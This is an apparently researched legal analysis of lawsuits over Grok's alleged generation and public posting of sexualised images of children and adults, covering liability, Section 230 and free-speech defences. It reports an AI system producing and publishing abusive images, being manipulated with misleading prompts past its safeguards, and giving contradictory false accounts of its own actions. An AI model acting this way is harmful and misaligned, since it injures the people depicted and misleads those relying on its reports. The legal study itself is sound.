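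A contested order against Grok would be harder to get. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must normally show that she faces irreparable harm, that money cannot compensate for it, and that the order is fair to both sides and in the public interest. Doe could probably meet this test for the illegal files, but for the model she would need good evidence that it had memorised her images or still produced pictures of her, and that a narrower order wouldn't prevent further harm.

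## Liability for images Grok makes and posts on X

Doe could win her claims over the pictures Grok allegedly made of her even if she never proves what was in its training data. She would need to show that xAI itself produced or distributed those pictures, or that it is liable for helping the users who did. In a press release quoted by Gizmodo, her lawyer, Margaret Mabie, lists possessing, producing and distributing CSAM as crimes and adds that "xAI did all three". xAI blames users, saying in a November 2026 statement quoted by Silverman that the people who tried to make such material broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

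### From request to publication

A picture that ends up on X passes through four steps, and different offences fit each of them.

| Step | Who acts | Possible offence | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user | Production by the user, with xAI as a helper | Whether Masha's Law covers helpers |
| Generation | xAI's model, on xAI's servers | Production, § 2252A(a)(7) | Whether xAI is a producer, and whether it acted knowingly |
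| Storage | xAI | Possession, § 2252A(a)(5)(B) | Whether xAI knew what the file showed |
| Publication | Grok's account, which xAI runs on X Corp.'s network | Distribution, § 2252A(a)(2) | Whether xAI knew what the account was posting |

Federal law defines "producing" broadly, as "producing, directing, manufacturing, issuing, publishing, or advertising". A user who tells Grok what to make is arguably "directing" the image, and xAI, whose model makes it, is arguably "manufacturing" it. The definition doesn't limit an image to one producer, so the user's guilt doesn't absolve xAI.

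The March plaintiffs call the image "the model's own creation" in their *Class Action Complaint*, but the model would not have made it without the user's request.

xAI could borrow an argument from copyright law. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its central servers. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, because the company's system simply obeyed. But a recorder copies a programme that already exists. A Grok user may type ten words, and the model supplies the rest of the picture. xAI therefore looks like a producer in the ordinary sense, though the statute still requires it to have produced the image knowingly.

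A court can find that someone distributed files even if the transfer was automated. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), a man left abuse files in a shared folder from which strangers could download them. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, compared him to the owner of a self-service petrol station, who supplies fuel without pumping it. The Ninth Circuit later followed the decision. However, xAI will say that it didn't know what was in Grok's replies, whereas Shaffer knew what was in his folder.

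### The allegations and xAI's replies

The plaintiffs allege that xAI designed Grok to make sexual pictures of real people, advertised that ability, knew that some of the people were children, kept its safeguards weak and published the pictures.

On design, Doe says xAI wanted to "entice more users of both X and Grok". The March complaint goes further, arguing that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot be stopped from making them of children, because it has learned what both look like. On that theory, the dangerous decision was to allow adult sexual content at all, which the plaintiffs say every other major developer decided against.

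xAI can answer that adult content is generally lawful and that combining things it has learned is what makes an image model useful. The claim that nothing can stop such a model also seems too strong. The same complaint lists output classifiers as a standard safeguard. They could block many illegal pictures even if they missed some. But the March plaintiffs don't need to prove impossibility for their design claims. It would help them enough to show that xAI accepted a risk that its rivals avoided.

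The marketing allegations begin with a July 2025 post by an xAI employee, who said Grok's video tool would have a "spicy mode" capable of nudity. Musk promoted the tool in August, and xAI formally launched the mode on 20 October. Musk had defended the mode by comparing competition between AI tools to competition between VHS and Betamax videotapes, which the plaintiffs read as a reference to pornography on VHS.

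xAI's marketing of spicy mode promoted adult content, and its terms forbid sexualising children. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico claimed that American gun makers designed and marketed weapons to appeal to drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that many law-abiding customers wanted the same guns. The marketing of spicy mode may show why xAI tolerated a risk, but it doesn't show that xAI wanted anyone to make CSAM.

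The evidence that xAI knew of the misuse is stronger. According to the March complaint, a member of its technical staff replied on 1 January 2026 to a user who had raised the problem of altered photos of children. Silverman reports that, according to Oregon's complaint, xAI and X Corp. sent NCMEC 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December 2025 and 220,234 in January, an increase of 88%. These totals aren't limited to Grok's images, and xAI can present the reports as evidence that it was enforcing its rules. But it would struggle to deny that by early January it knew Grok was altering photos of children.

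The March plaintiffs also cite posts in which Grok's account acknowledged making such pictures. These posts deserve little weight because, as Hendrix notes, a chatbot's statements of this kind are unreliable. When the lead plaintiff in the January case complained to Grok about her altered photo, it replied that it had not made the picture and could not edit images.

The March plaintiffs allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards. That is overstated, because they also acknowledge that Grok's standing instructions told it to avoid creating CSAM. Other instructions told it to "assume good intent". Doe's complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, claims more modestly that the safeguards were "very weak". xAI said in a November statement that it screens every request and checks every output, but did not say when it began doing so. Weak safeguards are good evidence of carelessness, so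 they help the March plaintiffs' negligence claims more than Doe's federal claims.

The most distinctive allegation concerns publication. A social network normally hosts what its users post, but the reply containing the picture comes from an account that xAI runs. xAI can say that the user tagged the account expecting a public answer and that no employee approved the post. Those are good reasons to blame the user as well, but the account is still xAI's. This is probably the plaintiffs' most useful allegation, because it lets them treat xAI as a distributor rather than merely as someone who helped a distributor.

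xAI's reply to the whole argument is that the user chose the content and that a general tool doesn't know what it makes. The point about choice is weak by itself. If a customer orders a forged passport from a printer, both of them are guilty. But the printer can see that it is a passport. Grok is more like an automated photo lab that prints thousands of customers' pictures a day without anyone looking at them, so the dispute comes down to what xAI knew.

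### Knowing about some images or about one image

The knowledge requirement applies to Grok's outputs as well as its training data. xAI might have known that Grok would make some illegal pictures without knowing that any particular picture was illegal.

Silverman reports an estimate that, during the surge, Grok produced about one sexualised image that appeared to show a child every 41 seconds. Such images were only about one in 200 of those Grok posted. Someone who knew both figures would be practically certain that Grok would post another within the hour, but would think it unlikely that any given image was one of them.

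Criminal law generally requires knowledge of the particular harm or material at issue. A company building a long tunnel may know from past projects that a worker will probably die, but that doesn't mean it knowingly kills him. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court feared that sellers would stock only books they had read. xAI can make the same argument about an image generator.

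General awareness therefore probably isn't enough under § 2252A. Wilful blindness is also hard to establish, because one in 200 is far below the high probability it requires.

The plaintiffs can respond that a person who ships a box he knows to contain abuse images is guilty even if he can't say which images they are. This argument is stronger when applied to one account than to all of Grok. If xAI had caught a user making CSAM and let him continue, the chance that his next picture would be illegal would be far higher than one in 200. In February, xAI allegedly sent NCMEC a tip about the images of Jane Doe 4. If the account that generated them kept making pictures after that, xAI would find it hard to claim that the later ones surprised it.

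A company can also gain knowledge of an image after it is posted. The lead plaintiff in the January case reported her altered photo, but X refused to remove it, according to her complaint. It stayed up for three days, and more than a hundred people saw it. She was an adult, so § 2252A doesn't apply, but if the photo had been of a child, the same facts would support a strong claim for possession and a good one for distribution. Oregon's justice department says that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children identified by researchers were still public at least a week later. This figure helps prove knowledge only if someone had told xAI or X Corp. which images they were.

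xAI's statement that it checks every output could help either side. If a classifier passed a picture as harmless, the company has evidence that it didn't know. If the classifier flagged the picture and Grok posted it anyway, xAI has a serious problem.

Even then, xAI could argue that a program's result is not a person's knowledge. *United States v. Wilson* (2021) gives that argument some support. Google's software had matched a user's files to known abuse images, and the Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open them, partly because no Google employee had done so. But *Wilson* concerned searches, not liability, and it would probably be of little help to a company that sets its system to ignore warnings. The classifier's logs could be among the most important records in discovery.

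### If xAI only helped its users

If a judge decides that only the users produced and distributed the pictures, Doe will have to show that xAI aided their crimes, and recent Supreme Court decisions make that difficult.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which a gunman killed 39 people on behalf of the Islamic State. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The relatives said the companies knew the Islamic State used their services and did too little to remove it.

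The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a helper is liable only if it consciously and culpably takes part in the wrong, in this case the attack. The companies' algorithms treated the group's posts like any others, and failing to stop known misuse was not participation. Thomas added that the less help a defendant gives, the clearer its intention to assist the wrong must be.

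xAI resembles Twitter in offering a general service that it knows some people abuse. But nobody claimed that Twitter made the gunman's weapon, whereas Grok makes the illegal picture. The assistance is about as substantial as it could be, so a court might infer intent from less evidence. It would still need some evidence that xAI meant to assist the offence.

In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Court took an even stricter approach to copyright liability, reversing a billion-dollar verdict against an internet provider whose customers had copied music illegally. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that a provider isn't liable merely because it knows of the infringement and continues the service. A plaintiff must show intent, either through inducement or through a service "tailored to infringement", according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential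 Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*.

Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* explains that Sotomayor relied instead on the general law of aiding and abetting, including *Taamneh*.

*Cox* doesn't govern Masha's Law, but if a judge borrowed its test, Doe would probably lose on this theory. Grok has many lawful uses, and xAI's promotion of spicy mode encouraged people to make adult content, not CSAM.

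*Cisco v. Doe*, decided in June 2026, bears on whether a victim can sue a helper at all. The plaintiffs said Cisco's surveillance technology had enabled the Chinese government to persecute them for their religious beliefs. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* reports the Supreme Court's 8–1 holding that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. Like Masha's Law, that statute doesn't mention helpers, so the ruling adds to the argument xAI already has from *Central Bank*.

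It doesn't settle the matter, because the torture statute itself defines the wrong it covers, whereas Masha's Law relies on federal criminal law, which also treats people who help commit a crime as guilty of it.

Trial judges who have considered such claims under § 2255 have looked for intent. In *Doe v. Liberatore* (2007), a Pennsylvania judge ruled for a Catholic diocese because nothing showed that it had meant to help a priest commit his offences. In *M.A. v. Village Voice* (2011), a girl whose trafficker had advertised her on Backpage sued the site's owner. The judge found that wanting to profit from the advertisements was not the same as intending to assist the crimes. Neither ruling binds the court in San Jose, but they suggest that Doe should concentrate on what xAI did itself.

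### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested Harwood earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over what its system produced. Reuters called it among the earliest, according to Quartz (2026).

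xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts, uploaded non-sexual photographs and used "misleading prompts" to get sexual images of minors and adults. It says this breached its terms of service and caused "significant legal risk and reputational damage", a phrase quoted in PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026).

The company wants unspecified damages and a permanent injunction against him. It also wants him to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against xAI, under an indemnity clause in which the user promises to cover the company's losses, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The Irish Examiner reports that xAI has sued two users on this basis, though it dates both suits to late August.

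To show that it enforces its rules, xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. This ratio isn't a reliable measure of the reports' quality, because investigations take time and one offender can generate many reports, but it is consistent with NCMEC's reported finding that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports.

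The suit fits xAI's defence in one respect. If Harwood had to mislead Grok, the company had some safeguards and may not have known what he was making. Musk had similarly warned in public that people who use Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. That comparison treats the user as the source of the picture, even though a Grok user, unlike an uploader, doesn't already have it.

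The indemnity claim is harder to reconcile with the federal cases. Courts generally refuse to make one party pay for another's knowing crimes. If Harwood's alleged victims proved that xAI knowingly produced or distributed CSAM, the company probably couldn't pass those damages on to him. If they failed to prove it, xAI would owe no damages under § 2252A and could seek only its legal costs. The indemnity clause would matter more for claims such as negligence. Even then, one man probably couldn't pay a large judgment, and any money xAI took from him could leave less for the victims.

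In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick also objects that xAI is suing a customer for using the tool in a way the company made possible. This is a fair criticism of xAI's conduct, but it doesn't defeat a contract claim, because a company can forbid uses that its product makes possible. A ruling that Harwood "generated" the pictures wouldn't bind Doe or any other victim, because they are not parties to that case.

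### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. They can still raise other defences, such as disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable or arguing that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 doesn't apply to Doe's federal claims, because Congress decides what a plaintiff must prove under a federal statute and a state cannot remove a defence to it. Federal judges apply state law to state claims, so the March plaintiffs could use AB 316 for theirs. A judge might first have to decide whether California law covers plaintiffs who live in Tennessee, Wyoming and Wisconsin, and whether AB 316 applies to pictures made in 2025.

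AB 316 may not change much even where it applies, because xAI argues that users caused the harm, not that Grok acted alone, and the statute allows that argument. The law would matter more if Grok returned a sexual picture of a child in response to an innocent request. xAI would then have no guilty user to blame, and AB 316 would stop it from blaming the model. Under § 2252A, the company could still argue that it didn't know.

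### Public posts, private images and other companies' apps

A plaintiff's claim is strongest when Grok posted the image publicly, because xAI's model made the image, xAI's account published it, and strangers could see and report it. The post also records the request, the picture and the time. Doe alleges that Grok's pictures of her spread on X, so if she can identify the original posts, she will have this kind of evidence.

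When Grok delivers a picture privately, xAI has still generated it and sent it to someone, and sending a file to one person can be enough to count as distribution. xAI could reply that it was only returning the user's own creation, much as a photo lab returns prints. The plaintiff would have more difficulty proving that xAI knew about the picture. No member of the public can report a picture that only one user has seen, so xAI's own checks may be the only way it could learn of it.

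Private images may also be worse than public ones. The March complaint cites a researcher who reviewed 800 archived links to pictures and videos from Grok's Imagine tool and found that just under 10% appeared to include CSAM. The links weren't a random sample, so the figure doesn't show how common such material was.

The claim is weakest when the user goes through another company's app. The man who made the images of the original March plaintiffs didn't use Grok's chatbot or X, Michigan Public (2026) reports. He allegedly used an app that relied on xAI's model. The plaintiffs say the model still ran on xAI's servers, and they call the app a "cut-out" that let xAI profit while trying to avoid liability.

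But xAI may have known only the app's operator and not the person typing the request. The plaintiffs must also prove that the app used xAI's model when he made the pictures. Police told one girl's mother that it did, but xAI announced the Grok Imagine service for outside developers on 28 January 2026, about a month after his arrest. An earlier licence or a different xAI service could explain how the app had access before then, and the companies' contracts and server logs should show which.

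Where the model runs also matters. The March plaintiffs' claims against Stability AI concern open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Stability AI may never receive the request or hold the finished picture, so the plaintiffs have to focus on how it trained and released the models. If xAI kept its model on its own servers, as the plaintiffs allege, it had a chance to check each picture before sending it.

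## Section 230 and First Amendment defences

xAI could accept Doe's account of how Grok made and posted the pictures and still argue that she can't sue over them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a judge decided that users, not xAI, provide Grok's pictures, much of Doe's case could end before xAI had to hand over any records. The company could also invoke the First Amendment.

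xAI doesn't appear to have raised Section 230 in any Grok case yet. X Corp. has used it elsewhere, arguing that it overrides a Minnesota law against some election deepfakes. A federal judge threw out that claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Plaintiffs are already preparing for the argument. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her. The Verge quotes her complaint as calling the material Grok generates and publishes "xAI's own creation".

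### The three-part test

In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 protects a defendant only if it meets all three parts of a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009):

- The defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service.
- The plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker.
- The information at issue came from another "information content provider".

The defendant must prove that it qualifies for Section 230 immunity. xAI should easily meet the first requirement, that it provides an "interactive computer service", because the term covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Grok's app and its account on X both do that.

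The second part depends on the legal duty behind each claim. The court asks whether the duty comes from the defendant's role as a publisher, and whether the defendant could comply without monitoring or removing other people's content. The ban on producing child pornography applies equally to a photographer who never publishes anything, so Doe's production claim probably doesn't treat xAI as a publisher. Her distribution claim seems to.

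*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) shows how a claim about product design can avoid Section 230. A Snapchat filter displayed how fast a user was travelling. A passenger opened the app shortly before a fatal car crash, and the parents of two of the victims sued, saying the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap could have fixed the filter without altering anything its users posted.

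The March plaintiffs can similarly argue that xAI could have left out Grok's spicy mode, or filtered its training data, without changing or removing anyone's posts. A claim that xAI should have checked each finished picture is closer to a claim about monitoring content, so xAI would have a better chance of defeating it if the picture counts as the user's content.

Most of the dispute would be about the third part. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A picture can therefore have two creators, and showing that the user was one of them doesn't protect xAI if xAI was the other.

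### Material contribution

The leading case on this question is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. Two fair housing groups accused it of discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Section 230 therefore didn't protect the compulsory questions or the matching system, but it did protect an open text box where users could write what they liked.

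Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that a website operator who corrects the spelling in a user's post keeps Section 230 immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art loses it, because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel. The example fits Grok well, because when a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a child and Grok returns an illegal one, the model has supplied the part that makes it illegal.

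The example helps Doe less if the user uploaded an image that was already illegal. If Grok had only sharpened or cropped it, the illegality would have come entirely from the user, and xAI would have a respectable claim to immunity. That claim would be weaker if Grok had generated a new sexual picture based on the old one. Still, the upload theory could make it harder for Doe to get past Section 230, even though it makes it easier for her to meet the definition of an identifiable minor.

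### Doe v. X Corp.

The Ninth Circuit's most important recent ruling on Section 230 and CSAM concerned X, formerly Twitter. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc*, Judge Danielle Forrest (2025) recounted the plaintiffs' allegations that a trafficker posing as a classmate on Snapchat obtained images from two boys, one of them 13, and blackmailed them into making more. The plaintiffs alleged that a video of the images later appeared on Twitter.

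One boy reported the video and sent identification, and his mother reported it too. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation of its policies. The posts received more than 150,000 views before Twitter removed them, nine days after the first report and only after the Department of Homeland Security had intervened.

The boys brought 13 claims. By the time of the August 2025 opinion, the results on the main ones were:

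| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing and distributing child pornography, under Masha's Law | Barred | It challenged Twitter's decision to leave up a user's post |
| Benefiting from sex trafficking | Barred | Twitter could avoid the benefit only by removing posts, and it had not itself taken part in trafficking |
| Failing to block reported posts during a review | Barred | Removing posts is a publisher's decision, even if software does it |
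| Search tools and hashtags that helped people find CSAM | Barred | The tools were neutral, and policing hashtags is a publisher's task |
| Making CSAM too hard to report | Survived | Twitter could improve its reporting tools without monitoring or removing posts |
| Failing to report the video promptly to NCMEC | Survived | The duty begins once a company knows of the material, and reporting it doesn't require removing it |

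The two surviving claims went back to the trial court, which still has to decide whether California law supports them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticised even this limited opening in a post on his blog titled *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*. The boys asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and NCMEC, Senator Josh Hawley and 17 states led by Florida filed friend-of-court briefs. The justices denied review on 18 May 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026). The denial doesn't mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

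The result on Masha's Law is a weak precedent against Jane Doe 1, who is suing under the same statute. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the earlier claim in 2023 in a short, unpublished decision, which doesn't bind other courts, and in 2025 it declined to reopen the question.

The most important factual difference is that xAI could have avoided liability by not making the picture, whereas Twitter could have avoided it only by taking down a video that a stranger had made and posted. Everyone agreed that the video of the boys came from someone else, so the judges in the Twitter case never had to apply the material contribution test to it.

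*Doe v. X Corp.* would matter more if Jane Doe 1 sued over copies of her original abuse images that users had posted on X. Those are third-party uploads, and Section 230 would probably bar a claim that X Corp. should have removed them. Section 230 might also protect X Corp. when Grok made the picture. Because xAI is a separate company, X Corp. could argue that xAI was "another information content provider" and that X Corp. only hosted the result. Plaintiffs would answer that X Corp. helped build Grok into the network and so shares responsibility for what Grok posts there.

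### Section 230 and generative AI

Swift wrote in January 2026 that US courts had not yet decided whether a generative model creates content or only hosts it (*Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*). The ruling since then that comes closest to deciding this question is from the same federal district as Doe's case.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they lost money to scammers who advertised on Facebook and Instagram, allegedly using a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisements. On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes his account of an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an advertisement about 10% weekly returns. The tool produced one and added a promise of "steady weekly income with our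 proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without the scammers' ideas, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

He distinguished a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam advertisements, not that its AI had written them, and Section 230 barred their claims. *Doe v. X Corp.* differs from the Grok cases in roughly the same way.

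*Bouck* followed *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which an Australian businessman sued over advertisements that used his likeness to sell fake investments. Judge P. Casey Pitts, who now has the January case against xAI, found a factual dispute about how far Meta's tools had shaped the advertisements and let the suit continue.

Neither judge made a final finding that Meta had created the content. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because a federal securities statute barred state-law claims based on Meta's own false statements. The argument that had overcome Meta's Section 230 defence therefore led to the dismissal. Doe doesn't face that bar because her case doesn't involve securities, but the more she stresses that xAI made the pictures, the more she has to prove about what xAI knew.

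*Bouck* may help her there too. Meta argued that it didn't know what the advertisements contained because software had reviewed them. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Doe could make the same argument about xAI's automated checks. But Seeborg was applying California's law on aiding fraud to advertisements he considered obviously fake. Goldman also thinks he dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge.

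To distinguish *Bouck*, xAI could argue that Meta's tool added false promises the user hadn't requested, whereas Grok made what its users asked for. It could also cite *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) to argue that Grok is a neutral tool that transforms what people give it. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that Yelp didn't become a content provider by turning customers' ratings into a single star score. *The Pipe Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, makes a broader case for protecting generative AI platforms. It cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), but the AI in that case moderated users' posts rather than creating new content.

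A policy argument also supports immunity. Jess Miers, a legal scholar, told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and "the user deliberately circumvents them". This argument would matter most if xAI could prove that its safeguards were reasonable when Grok made the pictures. But immunity under Section 230 doesn't depend on how careful a service was, so the argument fits better as a defence to negligence, or as evidence that xAI lacked knowledge.

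xAI might also say that a model only remixes material from its training data, all of which came from other people. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, has an answer to this that Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* repeats: people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and that doesn't excuse them when the result is defamatory.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House of Representatives, told The Washington Post in 2023 that it doesn't protect what generative AI tools create. Judges give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, but both men base their view on the text's distinction between creating content and hosting it. At a Supreme Court hearing that year, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content.

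Goldman, who generally favours a broad Section 230, has suggested that courts might treat the model and its user as co-creators. If they did, xAI would seem to lose its Section 230 defence, because the statute's definition of an information content provider includes anyone responsible "in part" for creating the content.

I think Doe has the stronger argument for any picture in which Grok supplied the illegal content. Munger, Tolles & Olson, which represents technology companies, reports in *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss. Quinn Emanuel, which represented X Corp. against the two boys, sees a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims rather than a general retreat from Section 230. The firm notes that OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia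 in 2025 under ordinary fault rules, partly because it had warned users.

If the judge in San Jose rejected the Section 230 defence, xAI would normally have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it could appeal. Meta recently tried to appeal immediately after a trial judge refused it Section 230 protection from several claims. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals on 10 August because it did not yet have jurisdiction over them (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A judge can make an exception by certifying a question for early review, as happened in the Twitter case.

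### Criminal law and sex trafficking

Section 230 doesn't affect the enforcement of federal criminal law, and the exception expressly lists chapter 110 of the criminal code, on the sexual exploitation of children. Masha's Law is part of that chapter, so Doe could argue that her suit is a way of enforcing chapter 110.

Courts have mostly held that Section 230's exception for federal criminal law does not cover civil suits, even those that rely on a criminal statute. In *Doe v. Bates* (2006), a federal judge in Texas limited the exception to prosecutions, a reading supported by its heading, "No effect on criminal law". The Ninth Circuit took the same view in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), a terrorism case, although the Supreme Court later vacated that decision for other reasons. Federal prosecutors can therefore charge a company over conduct for which Section 230 may stop a victim from suing.

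Congress made a separate exception for sex trafficking in 2018, in a law known as FOSTA. It lets victims bring civil claims under the federal trafficking statute if the conduct behind the claim violates the criminal ban on sex trafficking. The explicit mention of civil claims in FOSTA is further evidence that the older exception doesn't include them.

FOSTA matters to the March plaintiffs because they have a trafficking count. If a judge decided that Grok's images were users' content, that count might survive even if their Masha's Law counts did not. Doe can't rely on FOSTA if, as published accounts suggest, she hasn't pleaded trafficking.

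Section 230's exception for sex trafficking claims is narrow. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that it applies only if the website itself violated the criminal statute by knowingly benefiting from knowingly taking part in trafficking. Turning a blind eye is not enough. Twitter escaped liability on this ground even though it had reviewed the boys' video. General advertising revenue also didn't count as a benefit from trafficking, because Twitter earned it from every kind of post.

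The March plaintiffs have better facts on both points. Grok allegedly made the images, which is more active than leaving them online, and xAI charged subscribers for the feature that made them. But the plaintiffs would still have to prove that xAI knew what it was taking part in, and that altering a photograph can be a commercial sex act.

Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law. It is unlikely to cover the March plaintiffs' right of publicity claim, because the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), and the right of publicity comes from state law.

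### Protection for companies that report CSAM

A company that finds CSAM has to handle it to report it. Section 2258B of Title 18 therefore bars civil claims and criminal charges "arising from the performance" of an online provider's duties to report such material to NCMEC and preserve it. The protection does not apply if the provider engages in intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice, recklessly disregards a substantial risk of physical injury, or acts for a purpose unrelated to those duties.

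If xAI found a picture of Doe, reported it and kept a copy for the police, Doe couldn't sue over that copy. She could still sue over the picture's creation and Grok's public post, because neither was part of making the report.

The harder case is a company that reports late or leaves things out, as with the allegedly incomplete report about Jane Doe 4 in the March case. Under *Doe v. X Corp.*, Section 230 wouldn't bar a claim that xAI failed to report what it knew. xAI could then argue under § 2258B that the claim arises from how it performed its reporting duties. The plaintiffs could reply that withholding material is a failure to perform those duties, or that xAI withheld it deliberately. *Doe v. X Corp.* doesn't address § 2258B, so this question remains open.

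### Whether Grok's output is speech

xAI would want to argue that the First Amendment protects Grok's pictures as speech, either its own or its users'. Calling them its own would undermine a Section 230 defence, which requires that someone else provided them. xAI can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' rights, or by arguing the two defences in the alternative, but Doe's lawyers would surely quote each argument against the other.

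The best-known ruling on AI output as speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, who had become obsessed with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, held that the companies had not yet shown that the First Amendment barred the suit, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech, but she let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive them.

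Conway left room for Character.AI to raise the free speech defence again with more evidence, though some lawyers describe her ruling as a complete rejection of it. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, so the company never had to raise the defence again and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Doe needs *Garcia* less than other plaintiffs do, because the First Amendment probably doesn't protect child pornography showing a real victim, even if the pictures are speech. The First Amendment defence would be more useful to xAI against the adults in the January case, whose pictures may be neither obscene nor child pornography.

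### Minnesota's nudification law

xAI has made its fullest free speech argument against the state of Minnesota. A law that the governor signed on 7 May 2026 bars companies from letting people use their tools to "nudify" an identifiable person, meaning to produce a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original picture didn't show. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. xAI challenged the law on 27 July, five days before it took effect.

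xAI says the law bans speech because of its content and covers far more than it needs to. Mike Masnick partly agrees in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), noting that the law has no exception for consent and could apply to someone who edits a picture of themselves. The company also objects that it would owe the penalty regardless of fault. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one.

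In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the state's law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says with it. The office also denies that xAI can speak for its users, because the company forbids them to make nudified images of real people and has sued some who did. In August the state asked the judge to dismiss the case on similar grounds, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

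The arguments put both sides in an awkward position. Minnesota denies that xAI is speaking, arguing that Grok's image tool only helps users generate content, and quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a Section 230 case that a website won. xAI would make a very similar argument in San Jose to claim immunity. xAI's own complaint, as the state quotes it, refers to "images and videos that users create". Neither statement would bind Doe, who isn't a party to the Minnesota case.

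On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continues. To get a preliminary injunction, a party must normally show that it is likely to win on the merits and likely to suffer irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Frank found no irreparable harm, writing that xAI's delay of almost three months before suing "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also thought the public interest favoured the state "steeply".

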